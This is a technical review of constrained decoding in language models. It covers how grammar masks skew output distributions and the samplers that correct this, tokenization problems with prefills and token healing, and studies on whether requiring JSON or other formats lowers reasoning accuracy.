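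Nie and colleagues show that when the survival probabilities are approximate, the total variation distance at a single step is at most δ / (h̄ − δ). Here δ is the largest error in any estimate, and h̄ is the average survival probability of the tokens that masking would choose. The bound holds only if h̄ is larger than δ. If δ is 0.05, the distance is at most 0.11 when h̄ is 0.5. When h̄ is 0.1, the bound is 1, which is no limit because total variation distance never exceeds 1. The estimates therefore have to be most accurate when the model rarely finishes validly.

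Good estimates can take a lot of computation. In a test with balanced brackets and a small artificial model, Nie and colleagues estimated each candidate's survival probability from eight trial continuations. This reduced the distance from 0.418 to 0.018 but took 86 model calls per position. Looking one token ahead took almost no extra computation, but it reduced the distance only to 0.359 and increased it on some JSON schemas.

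### Training the model under the mask

GrammarRL, Tuccio and colleagues' method, changes the model instead of the decoder. The model generates several masked outputs for each training input. A frozen copy of the original model scores each output on how probable it is given the input and how well the input could be reconstructed from it. Reinforcement learning then raises the probability of the outputs with better scores.

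After training, generating each output takes only one masked pass. Across three tasks and three sizes of Llama model, scores rose by an average of 9.8 points out of 100. However, the training is not designed to reproduce the target distribution, and each new grammar requires more training.

### Guarantees, cost and closeness compared

All the methods in this table produce only valid outputs once they finish. Costs are relative to one masked output unless otherwise noted. The closeness figures come from different tasks and measures, so each can be compared only with the masking figure beside it.

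| Method | Guarantee of matching the target | Cost per output | Measured closeness to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | Exact | 1/Z tries; about 250 for SQLite scripts | Exact by construction |
| ASAp | Exact in the limit | 5.6 times the time on formulas | KL 0.351 after 100 samples (masking 0.165) |
| MCMC, ten steps | Converges without moving away | Up to 11 generations | KL measure 2.1 to 5.1 times lower than masking |
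| Importance weighting or sequential Monte Carlo, ten candidates | Exact as candidates increase | About 10 times | Not measured |
| AprAD | None | 4.2 model calls per token without a vowel; 1.02 on code | KL 0.154 on a three-letter example (masking 0.384) |
| AdapTrack | Correct relative probabilities among explored outputs | 1.2 to 1.6 times the model calls | KL lower than masking by 2.06 on string programs and 0.09 on formulas |
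| SHIM | None | 0.8 to 1.2 times the time, plus 1,000 training samples per grammar | KL 0.035 to 0.038 on formulas (masking 0.165) |
| GrammarRL | None | 1 time, plus training for each grammar | Not measured |

Rejection sampling is the obvious choice when most unmasked outputs are already valid. For a grammar that a service uses many times, SHIM needs the least computation at run time of the methods that have been measured to reduce the skew. MCMC suits cases where a stronger guarantee is worth running several generations for each output.

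### When the model's preferences are wrong

Matching the target restores the model's own preferences among valid outputs. This helps when the model prefers the correct one, as it did with `linalg.matrix_rank`, but the most probable valid output can be wrong. Even GrammarRL, which changes those preferences, takes its scores from the original model. When Tuccio and colleagues rewarded only an output's probability under the original model, their smallest model's score for classifying scientific abstracts fell from 0.384 to 0.288. They note that this reward tends to favour generic outputs that leave out information from the input.

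Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues also tested whether outputs closer to the target were more useful. They gave the SQLite scripts to a fuzzer, a program that looks for bugs by running software on many varied inputs. With scripts from the best version of MCMC, the fuzzer reached 33.7% of the branches in SQLite's code, compared with 28.3% for masking. But among the three versions of MCMC, those closer to the target reached slightly fewer branches.

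A better sampler also leaves the prompt unchanged, and Lee and colleagues traced most of the accuracy loss from required formats to the instruction in the prompt.

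## Does it matter where forced text is cut into tokens?

Developers write prefills and grammars as characters, but a model processes and generates tokens. A separate program, the tokenizer, converts between the two. The same characters can often be cut in several ways. For example, "processing" could be one token, or `process` followed by `ing`, or ten single letters. Most tokenizers always cut a given text the same way, so a model is trained mostly on that version. Forced text can produce a different cut, and the model then continues from a token sequence that was rare in training, even though the text looks ordinary.

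Both prefilling and masking can cause this. A format instruction in the user's turn doesn't, because no token can span the marker between that turn and the model's reply.

### Prefills that end inside a token

*From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. After "In the kingdom of the blind, the", GPT-2 gives the token ` one` a probability of 0.98. That token includes the space before the word, as English tokens usually do. If the developer ends the text with a space, the space becomes its own token, and the model would need the token `one`, without a space, to continue the proverb. GPT-2 gives that token a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and continues with "ills of the world are seen" instead.

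Forced text that ends partway through a word causes the same problem. In *Are you going to finish that?*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a small Llama 3.2 model the text "natural language processin". The model assigned "g" a probability of only 0.002. In its training data, "processing" was always a single token, so `g` never followed the tokens `process` and `in`. The unusual cut is therefore strong evidence that the word is not "processing".

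A toy example from *SuperBPE* (2025) shows why better training doesn't help. A model learns from equal numbers of the strings AA, AB and BB, and its tokenizer has a single token for AB. The training data then contains the sequences `A` `A`, `AB` and `B` `B`, so the only token that follows `A` is another `A`. Half of the strings that start with the letter A continue with B, but a perfectly trained model given the prefill `A` will never write B. Phan, Havasi and colleagues (2024) show in *Understanding and Mitigating Tokenization Bias in Language Models* that neither more training nor more data removes this bias.

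### How much accuracy a bad cut costs

In English, a prefill that ends with a complete word and no trailing space is usually safe, because tokens rarely run from one word into the next. A prefill that ends with a complete word can still end partway through a token in Chinese, which has no spaces between words, and in German, which joins words into compounds. The same problem occurs in code, where tokenizers merge runs of punctuation. Xu and colleagues tested seven tokenizers and found that 14–25% of word boundaries in Chinese and 3–38% in German fell inside a token. For code, they counted the ends of punctuation characters instead, and 50–68% of these fell inside a token for every tokenizer except Gemma's, where 16–33% did.

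Xu and colleagues then asked models to repeat a sentence or a piece of code and supplied the start of the repetition, much as a prefill does. When the supplied text ended at a token boundary, Qwen3-32B continued correctly in 94% of Chinese, 89% of German and 88% of code cases. When it ended at a word boundary inside a token, the rates were 15%, 16% and 5%. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that larger models have learned more thoroughly how the tokenizer usually splits text, and so assign unusual cuts a lower probability.

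These rates apply only to text that ends inside a token, and the test counts any change of wording as an error. Some errors were harmless, such as a different Chinese word for "in", but small differences matter more in code. After a closing bracket, Qwen3-4B left out the colon that should have followed, because `):` is normally one token. Losses were smaller in translation, where several continuations can be right, but they were still large. Qwen3-32B's match with the reference Chinese text fell from 51% to 16%.

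### The space before an answer letter

Evaluators who score multiple-choice tests by comparing the probabilities of the answer letters can put the space after "Answer:" in the prefill and compare `A` with `B`, or make it part of each letter's token and compare ` A` with ` B`. *Mind the Gap* (2025) tested both on 15 open-weight models. On MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, every model scored higher when the space was part of the letter's token. The gains were all below 3 percentage points, but they moved Qwen 2.5 72B into first place, ahead of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. On another test, HellaSwag, Qwen 2.5 72B gained more than 11 points.

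The gap nearly disappears if the model reasons before it answers. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, the gap shrank from 2.5 points to 0.5, which was not statistically significant.

The same choice arises with masking. In *Lost in Space*, Hamilton and Mimno (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B to rate the similarity of "train" and "underground" from 1 to 5. The rating depended on whether the mask allowed digits with a leading space or without one. Across four labelling tasks, tokens with a leading space improved performance by 5–10%. But the change did not affect the two Phi models, and for the other models a line break before the answer worked about as well as the space.

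### Masks that forbid the usual tokens

A grammar describes text in symbols such as a quotation mark, a number or a stretch of whitespace. Tokens often span more than one of these symbols. The token ` "`, for example, contains a space and the quotation mark that opens a JSON field. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev, 2024) calls these "bridge tokens". A simple mask allows only tokens that fit within the next grammar symbol, so it forbids bridge tokens even when their text is valid.

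This fault is separate from the skew caused by differing survival probabilities. That skew arises even when the mask allows every valid token. In one example by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, an unmasked model starts a JSON object with a brace and a line break, then writes ` "`. With the simple mask, it writes a tab instead and keeps inserting tabs throughout the rest of the object.

Their method, DOMINO, allows the bridge tokens. Before generation, it works out which grammar symbols each vocabulary token would finish, pass through or begin from every possible position. During generation, a parser checks which of these sequences the grammar permits. For example, with a grammar for sums and the partial output `(12`, a simple mask allows another digit, `+` or `)`. DOMINO can also allow the token `+1`, which ends the first number, supplies the plus sign and begins the next number.

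Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call masking "minimally invasive" if the masked model can still produce every valid output it could produce without the mask. DOMINO meets this definition if it looks far enough ahead to include every bridge token, but it doesn't correct the skew from survival probabilities.

The tests of DOMINO used 400 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and 400 examples from CoNLL-2003, where the model has to find names in text. Every prompt contained five worked examples in JSON, so the comparison shows the effect of the constraint rather than that of the format instruction.

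| Method | Mathematics, Mistral 7B | Mathematics, Llama 2 13B | Names, Mistral 7B | Names, Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 41.5% | 26.2% | 21.0% | 9.0% |
| Guidance, fixed template | 34.5% | 15.2% | 9.8% | 6.2% |
| llama.cpp grammar | 37.5% | 23.7% | 11.7% | 8.0% |
| DOMINO | 41.8% | 26.2% | 21.0% | 9.0% |

The template in Guidance, an open-source tool, inserts the fixed parts of the JSON, so the tokenizer, not the model, splits them into tokens. A version of the template with flexible whitespace recovered most of the loss, scoring 40.3% on mathematics with Mistral 7B.

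DOMINO without any lookahead, which forbids bridge tokens, scored 30.8% on the same problems. Looking one symbol ahead lowered the score to 10.0%, so allowing only some bridge tokens can be worse than allowing none. Without bridge tokens, Llama 2 could not write a list of more than one object, which it needed for multi-step solutions.

With 400 problems, the margin of error on a score near 40% is about 5 points either way. The 0.3-point difference between DOMINO and no constraint is meaningless, but the 11-point losses are unlikely to be due to chance. The models date from 2023, and the table describes the tools as they were in early 2024. Newer software can align tokens with grammar symbols much faster. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025) reports preparing a grammar 17.71 times faster than earlier methods.

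### Masks that allow every cut

When a grammar allows every valid token, the model can still produce the same text from different tokens, such as four spaces followed by `"house"`. Zhang and Arora (2026, *Grammar-as-a-Drafter*) found that Qwen3.5-0.8B gave a single space a slightly higher probability than the three-space token its tokenizer would normally use there. The model then continued with short tokens, splitting even "house" into three, and its outputs took about 40% more tokens.

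Zhang and Arora tested a way to speed up masking by inserting the forced text directly, split into tokens in the usual way. The required text was the same with both methods, but the values the model chose often differed. Across several models and settings, the two methods agreed on 85–96% of fields with a fixed list of options, 47–69% of numbers and 50–74% of free-text fields.

These differences don't show that either cut is better. Zhang and Arora scored both versions with Qwen3.5-0.8B itself, and the version with the usual cuts was more probable for 31 of 64 requests. They did not measure accuracy.

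With familiar strings, a model may always use the tokenizer's usual cut, even when the mask allows others. In *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (2026), Qwen3-8B chose from lists of 500 to 5,000 fixed strings under a mask that allowed any cut, and it used the usual one in all 400 samples. Developers who don't want to rely on this can use the method in *Tokenization as Finite-State Transduction* (Cognetta and Okazaki, 2024), which builds masks that accept only the usual cut of each valid string.

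Token boundaries can also change in text the model wrote itself. Agent software usually stores a model's replies as text and tokenizes them again for the next call. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports that the new tokens can differ from the ones the model sampled. This probably matters less than a bad cut where generation starts, since Xu and colleagues cite evidence that models still understand text split into unusual tokens earlier in the context.

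### Token healing

Token healing repairs the end of a prefill. The decoder removes the last token, then allows only next tokens that begin with the removed characters. After that, the model generates freely. In the proverb example, the decoder removes the final space and allows only tokens that begin with a space. The most likely of these is ` one`, so the model completes the proverb.

Removing the last token of the forced text is not always enough. GPT-2's tokenizer cuts "Hello, worl" into `Hello`, `,`, ` wor` and `l`. If the `l` is removed, the most likely token that begins with "l" is `l` again. This restores the original tokens, and the most likely next token gives "worlwide". Removing more tokens can help, but in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025) found slightly lower accuracy when they removed four tokens than when they removed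 two. They believe this is because the model often cuts the removed text in unusual places when it regenerates it.

Token healing also repairs the tokenization only where free generation begins. It leaves most of a template's fixed tokens unchanged, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues still saw large differences in output with healing switched on.

### Exact sampling by character or byte

Continuations of a prefill follow the same distribution as the model's own replies with that opening only if the openings match token for token. Someone who writes a prefill as text usually wants to sample from all replies that start with those characters, however the model splits them into tokens.

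Vieira and colleagues show how to compute this exactly by listing every token sequence that covers the given text, letting the last token run past its end, and adding up the probabilities. In the toy example, text that starts with the letter A can begin with the token `A` or the token `AB`, each with probability 1/3. The chance that the next letter is B is therefore (1/3) / (2/3) = 1/2, which is correct. For "Hello, worl", the sequence that ends in ` world` has 98.2% of the total probability.

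The number of such sequences can grow exponentially with the length of the text. Hayase and colleagues' ByteSampler considers only sequences that the tokenizer itself could produce. These differ only near the end of the text, so there are few to compare. ByteSampler draws one according to its probability, and the model then generates normally. For 100-character excerpts, this added computation equivalent to 0.72 tokens on average. The method ignores any probability that the model gives to sequences the tokenizer could not produce, so it is exact only if that probability is negligible.

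The table shows the share of correct continuations in two sets of tests. Xu and colleagues ran the repetition tests, in which the text ended inside a token. Hayase and colleagues cut ordinary documents at random characters and asked for the next character, which is harder to predict.

| Test and model | No repair | Token healing | ByteSampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition, Chinese, Qwen3-32B | 15.4% | 99.1% | 100% |
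| Repetition, German, Qwen3-32B | 16.4% | 83.2% | 100% |
| Repetition, code, Qwen3-32B | 5.1% | 94.1% | 100% |
| Next character, English, OLMo2-1B | 29.5% | 71.6% | 81.6% |
| Next character, Chinese, Qwen3-1.7B | 32.8% | 49.2% | 52.7% |

Three researchers worked on both papers, so the repetition tests are not an independent check of ByteSampler. Even so, token healing recovers most of the loss in every row and is much simpler to build than ByteSampler.

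ByteSampler can also generate a whole reply one byte at a time (an English letter is stored as one byte). This is slower than generating tokens, and a prefill needs the correction only once, at its end.

Developers can also retrain the model. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) describes converting a 27-billion-parameter model to read and write single bytes, which leaves only one way to cut any text. The converted model kept most of its abilities but generated text more slowly and lost some of its knowledge of individual characters. DeepSeek-V3's developers instead randomly split some punctuation tokens during training but, according to Xu and colleagues, published no test of whether this helped.

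## Does asking for JSON or another format make models reason worse?

Asking for a format often makes models reason worse, usually by a few percentage points, but the loss depends heavily on the model. In a 2026 comparison of ten models, all six open-weight ones solved fewer problems on average when the prompt asked for a format, while three recent closed models did almost as well as without one. Some tests from 2024 showed much larger losses, partly because the format made the model write its answer before its reasoning.

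### The losses that started the dispute

Tam, Wu and colleagues compared freeform answers with structured ones in *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024). They got structured answers in three ways. First, they told models in the prompt to reply in JSON, XML or YAML, which are text formats for data. Second, they used JSON mode, a setting for producing valid JSON that they treated as masking. Third, they had models answer in prose and then convert the answer.

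The reasoning tasks were solving GSM8K school mathematics problems, joining the last letters of several names, and tracking objects as people swap them. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the first two.

| Model | Mathematics, freeform | Mathematics, JSON instruction | Mathematics, JSON mode | Last letters, freeform | Last letters, JSON instruction | Last letters, JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
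| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6 | 49.3 | 29.9 | 56.7 | 25.2 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.2 | 47.8 | 65.4 | 77.0 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.7 | 48.9 | 65.4 | 70.1 | 28.0 | 7.6 |

In JSON mode, the models got almost none of the last-letter questions right. Tam and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo did badly because all its JSON-mode replies put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so it generated the answer before any reasoning. When models answered in prose first and then converted the answer to the required format, most scored almost the same as they did with freeform answers.

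The format instruction alone had mixed effects. Gemini's score did not fall on mathematics and rose on the last-letter task, while Llama's fell by 26 points on mathematics and 42 on the last-letter task. Scores also varied with the wording of the prompt. Across the nine versions that Tam and colleagues tried, GPT-3.5 Turbo's last-letter scores with a JSON instruction had a standard deviation of 29 points.

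Claude 3 Haiku scored 87% on the mathematics problems when the prompt asked only for JSON, but 23% when the prompt also specified the fields. About 60% of its JSON replies to these problems failed to parse, so formatting errors may account for most of that drop. Such errors don't explain Llama's 42-point drop on the last-letter task, where fewer than 0.2% of replies failed to parse.

JSON mode did better on classification. Gemini's accuracy at choosing among 49 medical diagnoses rose from 41.6% in freeform to 84.9% in JSON mode. Tam and colleagues suggest that limiting the possible answers reduced errors in choosing one.

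### Prompts, parsers and the order of fields

Kurt published a detailed reply, *Say What You Mean*, on the blog of .txt in November 2024. The company makes structured-generation software, including the Outlines library, so it has a commercial interest in showing that masking does no harm.

Kurt went through the stored prompts and outputs for Llama 3 8B. One JSON-mode prompt for the last-letter task included the instruction "You must use the tool" but did not mention JSON, list any fields or identify the tool. In another prompt, the worked example had two names, although every question had four. The freeform and JSON-mode prompts also differed from each other, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of the format.

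Kurt also objected to the scoring. Tam and colleagues had used Claude 3 Haiku to extract the final answer from each reply. Kurt scored one set of stored freeform replies three ways. A strict text pattern gave 35%, Claude gave 57%, and a more flexible set of patterns gave 61%. Long, Nguyen and colleagues deal with this problem in *LLMs Are Biased Towards Output Formats!* by reporting two scores, one for only the answers that follow the format and one for all answers.

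When Kurt reran the three reasoning tasks, masking scored higher on all three: 78% against 77% on mathematics, 77% against 73% on last letters, and 44% against 41% on swapped objects. But the 73% on last letters came from an unmasked prompt that already asked for JSON, so that comparison tests the effect of the mask, not of asking for a format. The 4-point difference is also only six of the 150 questions.

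Kurt's freeform prompt scored 66% on last letters without a mask, below the 73% for his JSON prompt. He had also rewritten the rest of the prompt, so the difference doesn't show that asking for JSON helped.

Castillo (2024), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs*, traced Gemini's losses to a software fault. Google's Python software sorted the fields in his schema alphabetically, which put "answer" before "reasoning". He renamed the answer field "solution" to restore the intended order. Gemini 1.5 Flash then scored 93.0% on the mathematics problems, compared with the 47.8% that Tam and colleagues had measured in JSON mode, and 81.3% on last letters, compared with 0.7%. He had also improved the prompts, so the field order may not explain the whole difference.

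Even with the fields in the right order, Gemini lost accuracy on one task, swapped objects. It scored 97.2% in freeform, 92.3% when the prompt contained the schema, and 86.2% when the schema was only in the service's settings. With three worked examples in the prompt, the scores were 92.7%, 98.4% and 85.0%. Moving the schema to the settings switched on the mask but also removed the schema from the prompt, so either change could have caused the loss.

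Companies have a stake on both sides of this dispute. BoundaryML makes BAML, a tool that can extract data from freeform replies. Its *structured outputs create false confidence* gives the example of a receipt-reading program that receives a photo of an elephant. If the schema has only receipt fields, the model has no way to report the mistake. This is a good reason to include an error field, but not evidence that JSON harms reasoning.

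JSONSchemaBench, a 2025 benchmark of structured-output software, also covered reasoning tasks. According to the blog post *Markdown Beats JSON* (2026), it found that masking could improve performance by up to 4% on tasks such as GSM8K and make generation about 50% faster. Like Kurt's reruns, this result is about masking and doesn't show how asking for JSON affects reasoning.

### Separating the request from the mask

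In "The Format Tax", Lee and colleagues measured the two effects separately. They define the format tax as freeform performance minus performance when a format is required, so a positive number is a loss. They tested six open-weight models and four closed ones on four tasks:

- MATH-500, 500 competition mathematics problems
- GPQA-Diamond, 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each
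- ZebraLogic, 500 logic puzzles in which the model has to work out which person or object has which property
- WritingBench, 500 open-ended writing tasks

The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown (simple markup for headings and lists) and LaTeX (a typesetting language). For the reasoning tasks, the prompt described the format with a schema or grammar, two worked examples, or both. Each prompt was run with and without a mask. The formats left room for reasoning before the answer, so a reversed field order can't explain the results.

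Lee and colleagues counted a correct answer even if its format was invalid. On MATH-500, they first used ordinary text matching, but it missed correct answers written in markup. They then had a language model judge whether each answer was mathematically equivalent to the right one, which reduced the average loss from 10.1 points to 6.6. Kurt's concern about parsing was therefore justified, but most of the loss remained after they fixed the problem.

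They then compared each open-weight model's structured answers with its freeform answers to the same questions. Six models, three reasoning tasks and four formats, each with and without a mask, gave 144 comparisons. The model did significantly worse with the format in 72 of them and significantly better in 4. At the 5% significance level they used, chance alone would produce about 7 significant results, split between gains and losses.

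Most of the significant losses were on MATH-500 (40 of 48 comparisons) and ZebraLogic (26 of 48). GPQA had only 6, but it had fewer questions, which makes a loss of the same size harder to detect.

The prompt with both a schema and examples lowered the open-weight models' scores by 3.9 points on average, and masking lowered them by a further 1.6. Lee and colleagues tested the two effects separately in 72 combinations of model, task and format, and found a significant loss in 39. The loss appeared with the prompt alone in 36 of these and came only from the mask in the other 3.

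The mask raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy fell slightly, from 57.3% to 55.7%. Accuracy with freeform output was 61.5%.

Masking has a small effect on average but a larger one on mathematics in JSON. Across the six open-weight models, asking for JSON lowered MATH-500 scores by an average of 6.6 points, and masking lowered them by a further 4.3. SmolLM3-3B's score fell by 11.9 points with the request alone and by 22.8 with the request and the mask together. A developer who needs JSON from a small model for mathematical work should therefore test the effect of the mask as well as the request.

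Lee and colleagues also counted how often a model answered a question correctly in freeform but got it wrong with a format. This happened for 24.1% of such questions without the mask and 25.9% with it. These rates are much higher than the average loss of a few points because other questions changed from wrong to right. The researchers also sampled only one answer per question at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so some answers would have changed between two freeform runs as well.

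Answers changed most often when the format made them much shorter or much longer. About 71% of structured outputs were shorter than the freeform ones, and the median difference was 162 tokens.

### Which models lost accuracy

The table shows each model's freeform accuracy and the average change across the three reasoning tasks. It covers single-pass answers without a separate reasoning stage.

| Model | Freeform accuracy | Change with format request | Change with request and mask |
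|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 points | −8.0 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

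Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most stable. Without a mask, its scores stayed between 0.3 points below and 3.3 points above freeform for every task and format. The companies don't publish enough about how they train these models to show whether the models resist the loss because of training specifically on formatted output, better general training or size.

GPT-5.4 nano handled both format requests and the JSON mask well. But when Lee and colleagues enforced XML with a mask, its accuracy on MATH-500 dropped by 59.4 points. The model stopped calculating and filled the answer field with text such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Its replies shrank from 130–200 tokens to 50–90. With the same XML prompt and mask, the older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% and GPT-5.4 nano scored 29.5%. Lee and colleagues think OpenAI trained the newer model for structured output mainly in JSON, and that this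 training did not carry over to other grammars.

Structure sometimes helped, for reasons that differed by model:

- SmolLM3-3B scored 22.9% on GPQA in freeform, below the 25% that guessing would give. The format narrowed its output to possible answers, which can raise the score without better reasoning.
- On ZebraLogic, 16% of OLMo 3.1 32B's freeform replies were guesses with no reasoning. The format required it to write some. Excluding those guesses removed the gain in three of the four cases that Lee and colleagues examined.
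- Nemotron 3 Nano often began its freeform puzzle answers with a table and filled it in before working through the clues. In JSON, it reasoned through them in order first.
- GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast also did better on the puzzles with a format. When Lee and colleagues checked 100 of these cases for each model, most of the freeform answers contained real reasoning errors, so the gain was not just a matter of scoring.

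A format therefore helps when it replaces a poor way of answering. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast did not show the same consistent gains on mathematics or science.

### Answering first and formatting afterwards

Adding examples or a fuller description to the prompt did not remove the loss in open-weight models. Separating the task from the formatting worked much better. Lee and colleagues had the model answer in freeform, with no mention of a format, then asked it in a second call to put the answer into the required format. This scored 6.8 points higher on average than doing both in one call. The two-call method was significantly better in 42 of 72 comparisons and significantly worse in 2.

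The gain is larger than the average loss, and many of the reformatted answers scored slightly higher than the original freeform ones. One likely reason is that the second call also included the question, which gave the model another chance to solve it. The extra call roughly doubles the number of tokens and makes the user wait longer.

A reasoning stage before the visible answer also raised structured accuracy, by 9.2 points on average, with significant gains in 43 of 72 comparisons and significant losses in 11. Much of that gain is not specific to structured formats, because the reasoning stage also improves freeform answers. For example, it raised Qwen3-32B's freeform score on MATH-500 from 84.4% to 93.7%. In a fairer comparison, with a reasoning stage in both conditions, structured accuracy on MATH-500 ranged from 3 points below freeform accuracy to 1 point above it.

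The reasoning itself changed little when the prompt asked for a format. Fewer than 3% of its sentences related to formatting, and its length depended mostly on the question.

On writing tasks, by contrast, asking for LaTeX lowered quality scores by 4.8 to 15.7 points across five models. The judge, GPT-5.2, gave similar scores after Lee and colleagues removed the markup, so the text itself was probably worse. Having the models write first and format afterwards reduced the loss to between 0.5 and 7.0 points, but adding a reasoning stage did not reliably help.

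### No effect in most tests of GPT-4o

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, which tested GPT-4o on eight reasoning tasks. Simple score comparisons showed gains, losses or no change, depending on the test. They then used causal inference to separate the effect of the output format from that of the instructions, and found no causal effect of the format in 43 of 48 scenarios. In three of the other five, the effect also involved the particular instructions.

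This fits the results for the newer closed models better than those for the open-weight ones. It doesn't contradict the losses in Qwen or OLMo, because those models may behave differently from GPT-4o. Finding no effect also doesn't rule out losses too small for the test to detect. Yuan and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3, which has a reasoning stage, was less affected by format requirements than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

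### Base models and instruction-tuned models

In *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, Schall and de Melo (2025) tested 11 open-weight models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They report that base models often benefit from masking while instruction-tuned models often do worse, but their results support this pattern less clearly than that summary suggests.

On SQuAD, a reading test in which the answer is a short passage from a text, two of the five base models improved, Llama 3 8B from 42.5% to 59.6% and Mistral 7B from 64.7% to 71.5%. The other three lost between 17 and 34 points, and all six instruction-tuned models lost between 2.4 and 11.3 points. The scoring may have favoured freeform answers, because a reply counted as correct if it contained the right passage anywhere, so quoting more of the text gave a model a better chance of including it.

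Five of the six instruction-tuned models had a higher share of correct facts when they wrote short biographies in JSON. They usually wrote fewer facts, though, and may have left out the ones they were less likely to get right. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, the tuned Llama model fell from 84.1% to 52.6% when it had to use JSON. Some IFEval instructions concern punctuation or formatting, and requiring JSON can make those hard to follow.

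Schall and de Melo chose the best prompt separately for each model, task and method, so these results combine the effects of the prompt and the mask. In another SQuAD test, they kept the mask but used the freeform prompt, which did not mention JSON. The base version of Mistral 7B saw its score fall from 71.5% to 4.6%, while the tuned version's score fell only from 73.7% to 70.9%. When a mask enforces a format, asking for that format in the prompt can therefore help, at least with base models.

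All 11 models did worse on SQuAD when a "thinking" field was added before the answer. Phi-3 dropped from 63.2% to 36.8%. This doesn't show that reasoning fields hurt on mathematics, because SQuAD involves finding a passage, which needs little step-by-step work. The normal SQuAD setup limited output to 64 tokens. If the same limit applied here, some explanations would have used most of it before the model reached the answer.

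For multiple-choice questions, Schall and de Melo prefilled `{"answer": "` and compared the probabilities of the possible answers. This tests the effect of a prefill, not of a grammar applied throughout the output. Most models' MMLU scores changed little, but the tuned Llama model scored 41.0% with the JSON prefill and 54.4% without it.

### Models with 3 billion parameters or fewer

The main test in *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) compares a prompt that asks for JSON with a mask that allows only an answer field. It covers three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, on arithmetic, logic and other short tasks. The mask raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100% but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%.

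For a program that can read only valid JSON, the loss was much smaller: 12.0% of outputs were both valid and correct without the mask, and 11.0% were with it. On arithmetic, 32.2% of the unmasked replies contained the right answer, but only 3.3% were also in usable JSON. The mask raised that figure to 5.3%. But it also turned many visible failures into valid outputs with wrong answers, which a program is less likely to notice.

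The two Qwen2.5 models lost 11.9 and 20.0 points of answer accuracy. SmolLM2-1.7B gained, because its JSON was poor without masking. In a separate check, Qwen2.5-3B fell from 39.0% to 23.7%, so the loss persisted at 3 billion parameters.

In a smaller study, four models did better when they had room to reason. They scored 26.8% with a mask that allowed only the answer, 36.5% with a mask that included a field for reasoning, and 40.7% when they reasoned first and formatted the answer afterwards.

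Ray found the largest drop in accuracy on a calendar task, in which Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn a meeting request into a JSON object. All 200 outputs were valid both with and without the mask, but the share with the right details fell from 91.5% without it to 48.0% with it. Almost every error was in the length of the meeting, such as 180 minutes instead of 30.

Masking in general can't explain this result. A mask never lowers the probability of a token it allows, so it can't make a correct, allowed output less likely if the prompt and any earlier reasoning stay the same. The model was also already writing valid JSON, so a mask that allowed every valid object would have removed almost nothing. The grammar was probably stricter than the validity check. For example, it may have required a particular field order or spacing, or forbidden some tokens the model normally uses. The result is a good reason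 to test masking software, but it doesn't show how much using JSON itself reduces accuracy.

### Why the results differ

Many of the disagreements come from what each experiment compared and whether the model could reason before answering.

| Study | Comparison | Reasoning before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tam and colleagues | Freeform with a format request or JSON mode | Not always in JSON mode |
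| Kurt | Same prompt with and without a mask | Yes, up to 250 characters |
| Castillo | Freeform with a JSON request or a schema setting | Yes, after he renamed a field |
| Lee and colleagues | Freeform, format request, and request with mask | Yes |
| Schall and de Melo | Best freeform prompt with best masked JSON prompt | No, except in one test |
| Ray | JSON request with and without a mask | No under the main mask |

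An answer-only schema stops a model from writing out its working, so we should expect worse results on mathematics. The schema matters much less for classification, where the model may not need any working. This is why Tam and colleagues could find large losses on the last-letter task and large gains on medical diagnosis with the same setting.

The results also depend on the baseline. Kurt and Ray both measured the effect of adding the mask to a prompt that already asked for JSON, so their baselines included any loss from that request. Tam and colleagues started from freeform and measured the combined effect of the request and the mask. Only Lee and colleagues tested all three conditions across many models with the answer after the reasoning, so their results are the best guide to how much the request alone harms reasoning.

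### Newer and stronger models

None of these accuracy tests includes the strongest models of late 2026. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast are smaller or cheaper models in their companies' ranges. The strongest models probably lose little accuracy with familiar formats, since weaker models from the same companies already lose little. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) found that the same prompting technique could be neutral for strong models and severely harmful for weaker ones.

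However, size alone does not reliably predict how much a model loses. Qwen3-32B lost more than SmolLM3-3B, which has less than a tenth as many parameters. GPT-5.4 nano's failure with XML also shows that a newer model can do worse than its predecessor in a format its training did not cover well.

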